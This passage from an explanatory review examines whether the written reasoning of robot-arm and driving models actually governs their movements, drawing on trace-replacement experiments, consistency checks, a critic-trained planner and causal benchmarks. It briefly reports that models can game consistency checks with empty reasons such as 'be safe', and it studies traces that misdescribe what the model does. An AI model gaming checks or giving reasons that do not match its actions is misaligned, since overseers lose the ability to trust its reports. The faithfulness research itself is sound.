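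Karnik and colleagues then ran 1,509 episodes with the new textures, lighting and distracting objects of LIBERO-Plus, because DeepThinkVLA succeeds too often on the original tasks to show any improvement. The arm succeeded in 78.9 per cent of episodes without the corrections and 78.3 per cent with them. The corrections turned 77 successes into failures and 68 failures into successes. The text evidently affected the arm's movements, but making it more accurate did not improve them.

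The researchers also compared the traces with what the gripper did. About 81 per cent of traces stated an intention to grasp or release something. The researchers counted an intention as followed if the fingers moved more than 2 millimetres in the matching direction during the next ten steps. Without corrections, the gripper followed the stated intention in 9.0 per cent of cases, moved its fingers the opposite way in 14.9 per cent, and did not move them in 76.1 per cent.

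The figure of 9.0 per cent is better than it sounds, because an intention to pick up a bowl can apply during the whole approach, while the fingers should close only at the end. In the tests by Trinh and colleagues, normal LIBERO-Goal episodes last 117 steps on average, or about 12 blocks of movement. An arm that grasps once and releases once moves its fingers in about two of those blocks, so even an arm that followed every intention perfectly might score only about 17 per cent.

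The movements in the wrong direction are harder to explain away. When the trace stated an intention to release, the fingers closed in 23.7 per cent of cases and opened in only 8.7 per cent. Some of these traces, like the one about the moka pot, were probably wrong about the situation. In those cases, closing the gripper was correct, and the arm did so despite the stated intention to release.

With the corrections, matching movements rose to 14.0 per cent and opposite movements fell to 10.4 per cent. This is a gain in correlational faithfulness, but it does not show that the text had begun to control the arm's movements. The figures would change in the same way if the arm moved exactly as before and the text merely described its next movements better. The share of intentions accompanied by any finger movement barely changed, from 23.9 per cent without corrections to 24.4 per cent with them.

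To test for a causal effect, Karnik and colleagues replaced the model's traces in 100 episodes. Some replacements reversed one kind of claim, for example by changing "grasp" to "release", and left the rest of the trace unchanged. The last column gives the 95 per cent interval for the change in success rate, in percentage points.

| Trace given to the model | Success (%) | Change from the original trace |
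|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86 | |
| Correct reasoning | 89 | −2 to +8 |
| Grasp claims reversed | 87 | −4 to +6 |
| Object claims changed | 87 | −5 to +7 |
| Position claims changed | 88 | −3 to +8 |
| Action choices reversed | 91 | 0 to +10 |
| Gibberish | 90 | −1 to +9 |
| None | 91 | 0 to +10 |

Neither removing the trace nor replacing it with the opposite advice did any detectable harm. The edits changed the gripper's commands in 19 to 27 per cent of the affected blocks, but gibberish had about as much effect (22 per cent) as meaningful changes. None of the edits detectably changed how close the hand came to the target object. As in the driving tests with ORION, changing the text disturbed the movements but did not direct them.

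In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) likewise found that a robot's movements can fail to produce the outcome described in a correct written plan. Their solution generates several candidate movements, predicts where each would lead and carries out one that fits the plan, so it does not rely on the model to follow its own text.

### The same corrections in a simulated car

Karnik and colleagues also applied their method to Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim, a driving simulator from NVIDIA, and the corrections did improve behaviour. In one scene, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow. The model's own trace called for accelerating because the light for going straight was green. Given a trace about stopping for the yellow arrow instead, the car slowed down, and the error in its planned path fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

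Overall, the share of correct traces rose from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent. A second vision-language model graded the traces from 100 scenes more strictly, but the share it marked correct still rose, from 67.8 to 79.5 per cent.

The researchers tested the driving on 888 clips and also reported results for the 300 hardest, where the uncorrected car strayed more than 30 metres from the reference route. For comparison, they had the model write four complete traces and used the one their network rated highest, which takes about as much computing time as correcting a trace word by word.

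| | Own trace | Best of four traces | Corrected trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, hard clips | 15.3% | 15.3% | 10.7% |
| Furthest distance from the route, hard clips | 67.3 m | 61.7 m | 59.6 m |
| Collisions, all clips | 16.2% | 16.3% | 15.3% |
| Furthest distance from the route, all clips | 28.0 m | 27.0 m | 26.4 m |

On the hard clips, collisions fell from 46 to 32, a statistically significant drop. Over all 888 clips, they fell only from 144 to 136, which could be due to chance. Collisions on the other 588 clips must have risen slightly, from 98 to 104.

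Selecting hard clips also favours any alternative to the original run, because the original run did badly on some of them only through bad luck that a second run would not repeat. This probably exaggerates the improvement in distance from the route, which was used to select the clips. It is less likely to explain the drop in collisions, since choosing the best of four traces had the same advantage and left the collision rate unchanged.

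The corrections more than doubled the number of statements about braking on the hard clips, from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total loss of speed after such statements almost tripled. Only the text differed between the runs, so this is further evidence that Alpamayo 1.5 acts on its text. But the car may have had fewer collisions because it braked more, whether or not the stated reasons were right. Inserting the same number of braking statements at random moments would test this.

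### Why the results for DeepThinkVLA differ

Both studies changed the objects named in DeepThinkVLA's trace but left the instruction correct. Trinh and colleagues measured a loss of about 20 points on LIBERO-Goal, while Karnik and colleagues measured a gain of 1 point (interval −5 to +7).

Redundancy explains why deleting the trace is harmless, because the correct instruction still specifies the task. It cannot explain the disagreement over objects, because the instruction was also correct when wrong traces, which contradict it, caused harm on LIBERO-Goal.

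The choice of tasks is a more promising explanation. In an earlier run on all four suites, swapping object names lowered scores by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal, 6.2 on LIBERO-Spatial, 4.7 on LIBERO-Long and 3.2 on LIBERO-Object. The average drop is 8.4 points, outside the interval from the later study. But this comparison is fair only if the 100 later episodes were spread evenly over the four suites, and Karnik and colleagues do not report whether they were. If the episodes were spread evenly over the three suites other than LIBERO-Goal, the expected drop would be 4.7 points, just inside the interval.

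They also do not specify whether the episodes used the original tasks or the altered ones in LIBERO-Plus. The 86 per cent success rate with the model's own traces suggests the altered tasks, because DeepThinkVLA fails only about 3 per cent of the original ones. Unfamiliar textures and lighting could make the model rely more or less on its text.

The choice of tasks may also explain the results for meaningless text. When Trinh and colleagues replaced every token of the trace at random, success fell by 16.5 points on LIBERO-Goal and hardly changed on the other suites. Gibberish could therefore have been harmless in the later study if few of its episodes came from LIBERO-Goal.

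The two edits may not have been equivalent either. Trinh and colleagues used a program that replaces every object name, including the names of fixtures such as the rack and the cabinet. Karnik and colleagues edited only blocks whose trace contained a relevant claim, and they do not describe how they chose the new objects. If the harm depends on whether the wrong object is within reach, as the five stove recordings suggest, the choice of new objects could matter a lot.

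Sample size alone is a weaker explanation. The earlier average has a 95 per cent interval of 4.8 to 12.2 points, which barely overlaps with the later average's interval. If both studies had measured the same effect on the same mix of tasks, results this far apart would occur only about 1 per cent of the time.

The two studies agree on other kinds of claim. Reversing words such as "left", "top" and "open" changed the success rate by no more than 2.5 points on any suite in the earlier study, and reversing claims about positions, grasps or actions had no detectable effect in the later one. This may also be why the corrections failed to help the robot arm. They mainly fixed claims about the gripper and the next action, which seem to have little influence on the arm's movements. Object names can influence the movements, at least on LIBERO-Goal, but the model already got nearly all the names right.

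A direct test would be to run both versions of the object edit on LIBERO-Goal, each with a correct and a wrong instruction, and record which object the arm reaches for. If the later edit was also harmful there, the choice of tasks would explain most of the conflict.

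## From simulators to real roads and robots

Researchers could settle the disagreement between the two DeepThinkVLA studies by rerunning the same simulated episodes with one more edit. On a real street, each situation happens only once and no computer holds a complete record of it, so Foutter and colleagues used recordings to study reasoning traces on real roads. They checked whether the parts of each trace were consistent with each other, instead of changing the text and watching how the car responded.

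They first checked whether ordinary training already improves a model's reasons. For 200 recorded scenes, an annotator compared what an Alpamayo model wrote before and after reinforcement learning. The planned path's sideways accuracy improved most reliably where the annotator preferred the new text. But paths often improved even where the text was no different or worse, so better driving is weak evidence of better reasons.

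### Five checks on each trace

Foutter and colleagues built a planner that writes a description of the scene, a justification for the coming manoeuvre, and a decision made up of a speed label and a steering label. It then outputs a path of 24 points covering the next six seconds. Suppose the planner has to go round a fallen tree that blocks the lane. The table lists the five checks, each with an invented example of a failure.

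| Check | What it compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camera image and description | The description includes a tree, but the road is empty |
| 2 | Description and justification | The justification relies on a free left lane, but the description puts a lorry there |
| 3 | Justification and decision | The justification is for going round the tree, but the decision is to stay in the lane |
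| 4 | Decision and path | The decision is to change lanes, but the path goes straight on |
| 5 | Justification and path | The justification is to slow down first, but the path keeps up full speed |

Each check gives a 1 or a 0, and the trace's score is the product of the five results, so one failure makes the whole trace inconsistent. The fifth check is still needed after the third and fourth because the decision labels are coarse, and a path can fit the label but contradict the reason given for it.

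Two details make the checks easier to pass than they appear in the table. In the second check, the AI judge is told to compare the justification with the camera image and ignore the description, so nothing directly tests the link between the description and the justification. The fifth check accepts any justification too vague to imply a particular movement. A planner could exploit this by writing empty reasons, as the language models in Self-CTRL did with "be safe".

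### What the checks can prove

Foutter and colleagues call a planner mechanistically faithful if the path comes about only through the trace, with each step depending on nothing but the step before. With o for the image, z₁ for the description, z₂ for the justification, z₃ for the decision and a for the path,

p(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

They then prove that such a planner passes all five checks if the judge makes no mistakes. The path can contain only information from the decision, the decision only information from the justification, and so on back to the image. Neighbouring steps must therefore match. The justification and the path must match too, because the decision is the only connection between them.

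Passing the checks is necessary for causal faithfulness but not sufficient. A planner could compute its path from the image and separately write text that fits, as agent A does with the kettle. It would pass every check even though its text had no influence on the car.

Even the first half of the argument assumes that each step follows from the last in a way a reader would find sensible. This assumption can fail. ORION's text changes its path, but an instruction to stop makes the path longer. A planner that always sped up after writing "stop" would fail the fourth check even though its text controlled the car. A failed check therefore shows that the trace would mislead a reader, not that the trace has no effect.

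### Training against a critic

The checks can also serve as a training signal, but the judge has to be fast and inexpensive to run. Foutter and colleagues collected 40,000 examples and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro mark each check as consistent or inconsistent. A quarter of the examples were annotations of human driving, and another quarter were the planner's output. In the third quarter, one part of each example came from a different scene, and in the last, Gemini had inserted a subtle contradiction. The team trained a much smaller model, Pinocchio, to reproduce Gemini's labels. On 250 new examples, Pinocchio's accuracy, averaged over consistent and inconsistent cases, ranged from 78 per cent on the second check to 94 per cent on the third.

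The planner's reward combines the path error, which is the average distance in metres between the planned points and those the human driver took, with Pinocchio's estimate cᵢ of the probability that check i is passed:

reward = −path error + Σ log cᵢ + a term for correct formatting

If Pinocchio gives all five checks a probability of 0.9, the sum of logarithms is −0.5. If one probability falls to 0.01, the sum is −5.0. One clear contradiction penalises the planner as much as 4.5 metres of additional path error.

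Training used about 100,000 scenes from the United States, and the main test used about 20,000 from Germany. Foutter and colleagues compared the result with those from four other rewards, all applied to the same planner after it had learned by imitation. The table gives the path error and the percentage of traces that passed.

| Reward | Path error (m) | All five checks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
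| None (imitation only) | 6.12 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 68.5 | 95.1 | 60.1 | 43.2 |
| Path error alone | 4.17 | 43.4 | 51.7 | 72.7 | 95.5 | 73.6 | 59.1 |
| Similarity to a reference trace | 4.28 | 57.5 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 97.4 | 78.3 | 64.8 |
| Confidence gained from the trace | 5.55 | 25.0 | 45.7 | 67.5 | 95.2 | 51.6 | 38.0 |
| Comparison with swapped traces | 4.20 | 43.9 | 55.6 | 75.5 | 95.6 | 73.4 | 58.3 |
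| Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4 | 69.2 | 86.4 | 97.3 | 82.5 | 71.1 |

With Pinocchio, 61.4 per cent of traces were fully consistent, 18 percentage points more than after training on path error alone, but path error was 16 centimetres, or 3.7 per cent, higher. The pattern was the same on 15,000 American scenes that the planner had not trained on, with 64.8 per cent of traces consistent, compared with 47.4 per cent after training on path error alone.

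Pinocchio's lead over the third row comes entirely from the last two checks, which compare the text with the path. It does worse on the first two, which depend on the camera image. The critic is also least accurate on those two, so its mistakes probably carried over to the planner.

The reward in the row for swapped traces is high when the planner's path is more probable given its own trace than given traces written for other manoeuvres. It is the only reward that involves replacing the text, so it comes closest to training for causal faithfulness. It hardly improved consistency, but consistency is the wrong measure for it, because a planner can depend more on its text without the text fitting the scene any better. Foutter and colleagues did not replace any planner's text in their final tests to see whether the path changed to match, so the experiment doesn't show which reward created the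 strongest causal link between text and path.

### When an AI system writes, labels and grades

Gemini wrote the annotations that the planner first learned to imitate, labelled the examples for Pinocchio, and graded the final results. A simulator stores the position of a duck as a number, but here the annotations, labels and grades all depend on whether Gemini's judgements are sound.

Four people therefore labelled 100 traces, and Foutter and colleagues compared their verdicts with Gemini's. They used Cohen's κ, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

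κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The first column below leaves out traces on which the four people split evenly.

| Check | Gemini agrees with the majority | Average κ between two people | Average κ between Gemini and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 of 90 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
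| 2 | 79 of 91 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 90 of 95 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 83 of 94 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 83 of 94 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

Agreement between Gemini and people is about as high as agreement among people, except on the second check. This is reassuring about Gemini but less so about the task, because one annotator barely agreed with the other three (κ of about 0.26) on whether a description fits the image. Those three mostly agreed among themselves.

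The headline figure also depends on Gemini getting all five verdicts right for the same trace. If its disagreements with the majority were independent of each other, all five would match in only about 56 per cent of traces. The disagreements probably cluster on difficult scenes, which would make the true percentage higher, but Foutter and colleagues report agreement only for each check separately.

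Random errors of this kind would affect all the planners and are very unlikely to produce an 18-point gap. The 3.9-point lead over the next-best reward is less reliable. Pinocchio learned what Gemini accepts from 40,000 of Gemini's examples, and its planner may have learned those preferences along with real consistency. Blind human grading of the two planners' traces would distinguish between these explanations.

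*CausalDriveBench* reports worse results for AI labels on a harder question. Its developers had Claude Opus 4.6 mark which objects in real street scenes were affecting the car, and people then reviewed every scene. They corrected at least one label in 46 per cent of the 3,189 scenes. Nine in ten corrections changed an object's causal role, most often because the model had labelled something as a cause when it was merely visible. After this human review, a separate audit of 365 of the resulting questions found only 3 errors.

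### Hazards painted into 66 scenes

Foutter and colleagues also tested whether their planner responds to rare dangers. They took 66 of the German scenes and used AI to paint one hazard into each camera image, such as a fire on the road, a car driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist, leaving the rest of the image unchanged. They then had Gemini compare each planner's output before and after the change, without telling it what the hazard was. Gemini judged whether the text identified the hazard, whether the path changed sensibly in response, and whether the text and path formed a consistent response.

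The published results are percentages, but because each scene had one completion, they correspond to small counts of scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's percentages fit a total of 65 scenes rather than 66.

| Planner | Text identifies the hazard | Path reacts | Consistent response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 12 (18.2%) | 21 (31.8%) | 5 (7.6%) |
| Path error alone | 11 (16.7%) | 16 (24.2%) | 3 (4.5%) |
| Similarity to a reference trace | 6 (9.1%) | 14 (21.2%) | 3 (4.5%) |
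| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 (16.9%) | 10 (15.4%) | 3 (4.6%) |

The 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5 thus comes from succeeding in five scenes rather than three. If the two models were equally good, eight successes would split at least this unevenly about 70 per cent of the time. The result is no evidence that training for consistency helps with rare hazards, and little support for the idea that the planner's traces affect its driving.

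Looking only at how the path reacts is more informative. Alpamayo 1.5's lead over the planner, 21 scenes to 10, is unlikely to be chance, although the two also differ in design and training data. Its lead over the same planner trained only on path error is smaller, 21 scenes to 16, and could easily be chance.

The table also contains a sign that the path bypasses the text. Pinocchio's planner reacted sensibly in 21 scenes but clearly identified the hazard in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the path improved without a clear statement of the reason. The planner may have reacted to the hazard directly from the image, which the consistency checks cannot rule out.

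### Knowing causes and acting on them

A driving model can only give correct reasons if it can tell which parts of a scene matter. CausalDriveBench tests this with 850 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. Suppose a car is crossing a junction on a green light, with a pedestrian waiting at the kerb and another car parked on the right. The light is *active*, because removing it would change how the car drives. The pedestrian is *dormant*, because one step into the road within the next half-second would make them matter. The parked car is a *distractor*, because it currently has no plausible way of affecting the moving car.

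The benchmark has 7,285 questions about such roles, for example whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Guessing would get 45.8 per cent right. The best of 13 models, NVIDIA's general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, got 70.6 per cent right. Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA built on a Cosmos-Reason model, got only 36.9 per cent.

CausalDriveBench suggests that the reward for matching words and movements may have caused this loss, by tying Alpamayo's reasoning to typical driving. OpenREAD, a driving model whose reward for good answers did not depend on its path, scored only 2.3 points below the general model it came from. But the comparison covers a few finished models that differ in many ways. The scoring may also contribute to the loss, since it counts answers in the wrong format as wrong. This is apparently why ORION got none of the multiple-choice questions right.

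Across the 13 models, the correlation between path error and the share of correct answers was about −0.1. CausalDriveBench concludes that language and driving are separate abilities in these models, but with so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.6 and 0.5. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which the researchers described a change in words, such as a light turning red, and asked for a new path. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7 per cent of cases. The best model, WiseAD, changed its path in the right direction in 48.7 per cent of cases, and Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 16.8 per cent.

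The benchmark's developers also replaced the reasoning of Alpamayo 1.5 in one real scene, where the car was accelerating through a green light. They tried five texts, calling for caution, an emergency stop, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn, and none changed the planned path. This conflicts with the CARLA tests, in which false sentences slowed the same model considerably. Familiar images could explain part of the difference, because the model relies less on its text when it has them.

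They cannot explain all of it, though, because the five texts still had no effect when the researchers hid the camera images and the car's recent motion, leaving the text as the only description of the situation. CausalDriveBench concludes that the part of Alpamayo that plans the path never uses the text, but the new words may not have reached that part. A test in which an inserted sentence does change the path would rule this out. Until then, a result from a single scene carries little weight against the CARLA results.

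These questions concern the causes of a human driver's behaviour, so they do not directly test whether a model can explain its own. A model could know that a parked car is irrelevant and still swerve because of it. It could also misjudge why the human slowed down but correctly report its own reason for slowing down.

### Correcting a robot in words

Experiments with real robot arms provide some evidence that text can guide movement outside a simulator. In 2024, researchers trained OpenVLA, then the strongest open vision-language-action model, to write a plan before acting. The plan, which they called an embodied chain of thought, covers the sub-tasks, the next motion, and the positions of the gripper and nearby objects. On difficult generalisation tasks, the success rate rose by 28 percentage points without additional robot data. The text also helped people see why the arm was failing and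 correct its behaviour in ordinary language.

The higher success rate shows that training with text improves the arm's behaviour, which Foutter and colleagues call functional reasoning. DeepThinkVLA showed that much of such a gain can remain when researchers remove the text. A successful correction is better evidence that the text affects the arm's behaviour, because a person changes the words and the arm then acts differently. But the correction usually also gives the robot new information and, like the reports injected in DaxDucks, may work as an instruction. It therefore does not establish that the robot's own text caused its earlier mistake.

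### An agent that announces its plans

SIMA 2 describes its intentions more freely than any of the driving models. In the space game *No Man's Sky*, a user asks what some egg-shaped objects are made of. The agent agrees to look, walks over, reads the on-screen text and replies that they are plants containing carbon. In a game it was not trained on, it says it will look around, identifies something in the distance as a possible campfire, goes there and reports that it has found one.

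*SIMA 2* mainly reports task success rates and does not measure whether such statements are true of the agent. The closest it comes to testing what the agent says is rewarding correct answers about the game during training, but those answers concern what is on the screen, not what the agent intends.

Some of the tasks test whether the agent recognises that it has finished, but they do so through its behaviour, by limiting how many further actions it may perform after reaching the goal. A simple extension would record what the agent says it will do at each step and count how often it then does so. This would measure correlational faithfulness with little extra work, since the developers already have recordings of the agent's play.

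Testing whether the agent's written reasoning causes its behaviour would take more work. When a user asks the agent to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it writes that the red house is the target and walks there. *SIMA 2* presents this as reasoning that changes behaviour, but the instruction already contains everything the agent needs, so the text could be a by-product. Researchers could change "red" to "blue" in the agent's internal text, leave the instruction unchanged, and see which house it visits.

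Fluent game commentary also may not reflect an ability to play. Gemini Pro wrote the reasoning that SIMA 2 learned to imitate, but a Gemini Pro model completed only 7.0 per cent of the tasks when it played the games itself. Most of the human recordings are similarly weak evidence of players' intentions. Where players described their actions afterwards, the descriptions did not cause the actions and may not match what the players had in mind.

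The developers addressed this with a second kind of recording, in which one person gives instructions and another carries them out. Because the instructions come before the movements and help cause them, this data is better suited to teaching an agent to act on language. However, the words are still someone else's instructions, not the player's own reasons.

### No record of what a model believes

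The DaxDucks simulator records where every tag is and what the agent has had a chance to see, so researchers can work out what the agent ought to believe. A recording of a real drive doesn't include a full list of the objects present or show what the model has noticed. Researchers usually substitute a description of what a human driver did. Foutter and colleagues had Gemini annotate the driving data, giving it the path the human would take over the next six seconds and a chart of the car's speed. The resulting justifications are guesses, made with hindsight, about the human driver's reasons rather than the driving model's.

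One way round this is to use the model's own reasoning to choose which object to test, so that researchers don't need to know beforehand which one matters. Manalu and colleagues remove from the image the object a driving model cites in its reasoning, then have the model write a new trace and plan a new path. If it gave a pedestrian as its reason for slowing down, both the text and the braking should change once the pedestrian is gone. As with the fallen tree, though, the test shows only that the path depends on the object, which may affect the path directly rather than through the text.

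Agents like SIMA 2 could also be tested in research environments that reveal their full state, such as Playhouse, a simulated home used in training SIMA 2. Its developers could hide objects there, move them while the agent is elsewhere, and compare where it says they are with where it looks, much as Roy and colleagues did with the ducks. Researchers could run the same test on a physical robot by moving labelled boxes between rooms. They would know where every box was, but would have to carry out each trial by hand.

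### Scenes that happen only once

Researchers can replace a model's text on a real recording, feed in the same images again and compare the two planned paths. But they cannot find out what would have happened if the car had followed the new path, or rerun the drive with a different traffic light. CausalDriveBench therefore had to construct its reference paths for altered scenes, and 177 of the 1,177 candidates failed a check that the car avoided collisions and stayed on the road. The remaining 1,000 are physically possible, but nobody can verify that a human driver would have chosen them.

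Experiments on real robots can't be repeated exactly, and this can hide an effect completely. Karnik and colleagues ran matching episodes in a simulator, so they could see that correcting DeepThinkVLA's text reversed the outcome of many episodes, turning some failures into successes and some successes into failures. On a real table, where the cup is never in quite the same place twice, they would have had only the two overall success rates, which were almost equal. They would probably have concluded that the text made no difference.

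Several methods restore part of the missing control. One is to paint hazards into real images, which changes one thing in a real street. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, warns that the edited situation has to be believable. Otherwise, a strange reaction may only show that the model has never encountered anything like the edited image. This applies to Foutter and colleagues' test, because none of the planners had trained on AI-generated images. The researchers therefore treat the scores as a rough sign of how robust the reasoning is, not as a measure of driving skill.

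A more complete method is to rebuild a recorded street as a three-dimensional scene, as AlpaSim does, and compute what the cameras would show from a new position. The car can then leave the recorded route, and researchers can run the same scene many times. The images look much more like the model's training data than CARLA's do, which should reduce the problem that Nguyen and colleagues faced when they tested the Alpamayo models on unfamiliar computer graphics. But the reconstruction becomes less reliable as the car moves away from the original camera positions, and a separate model is needed to make other road users react to the car.

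Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system, generates a world from a description or an image and updates the picture as the user moves through it. SIMA 2 learned only in games and research environments, yet it could find its way to landmarks in realistic worlds made by Genie 3. This suggests that skills can carry over from simple graphics to realistic ones, but it does not show that explanations do too.

Genie 3 also lacks the main advantage of an ordinary simulator, which is a list of the world's objects that a program can read. SIMA 2's developers checked whether it had completed a task in Genie 3 by having Gemini watch a video and give a score out of 100, with 50 or more counting as success. A test of explanations in such a world would again rely on an AI judge.

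Moving between real places also causes problems, though smaller ones. With Pinocchio's planner, a new country affected the driving more than the written reasons. Its path error was 12 per cent larger in Germany than in the United States, while the share of fully consistent reasoning traces fell by only 3.4 points.

### How much a report would have to contain

A reset like the one in DaxDucks works only if the report contains everything the agent needs. The planner trained with Pinocchio shows how hard this would be on a real road. Its decision combines one of 7 speed labels with one of 11 steering labels, giving at most 77 combinations, while its path consists of 24 points with three numbers each.

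Under the strict chain in Foutter and colleagues' proof, the path may depend only on the decision. A planner that had decided to stay in its lane would then have to choose the same path, or draw from the same set of paths, whether the road curved left or right. No competent driver could do this. The text leaves out the shape of the road and the distance to the next car, so the planner has to get them from the camera image when it chooses a path.

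A workable standard for real tasks would therefore be weaker. The image could determine the details of the movement, but the text would have to determine which manoeuvre the car makes. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* describes the corresponding test, in which changing the reasoning should change the action predictably and changing irrelevant words should not. If researchers replace "keep to the lane" with "turn right", the car should turn right and still follow the road's actual bend. By this standard, Alpamayo 1.5 did fairly well in CARLA and ORION failed.

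Longer reports would allow stricter tests, but they would contain more statements that could be wrong and take more time to write while the car is moving. SIMA 2 already has to make a similar compromise, keeping only a short history of the game in memory so that it can react quickly.

### Plans that nobody carries out

Foutter and colleagues' results all come from open-loop tests, where small changes in the path cannot accumulate as they did when Alpamayo 1.5 acted on false sentences in CARLA.

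Open-loop tests can also miss faults in the reasoning. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* points out that a trace may improve answers to questions about a recording yet make driving worse, for example by delaying an action or producing plans that conflict from one moment to the next. A planner that writes "go left round the tree" at one step and "go right" at the next could pass all five checks both times, since each check looks at a single trace. The survey recommends measuring how stable the reasoning is over time and whether the model recovers from a wrong statement.

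Foutter and colleagues say the next step for their planner is a closed-loop simulator. They could combine the missing tests in a simulated street rebuilt from one of their own recordings, by adding a hazard, replacing the planner's text in half of the runs, and letting the car continue driving.
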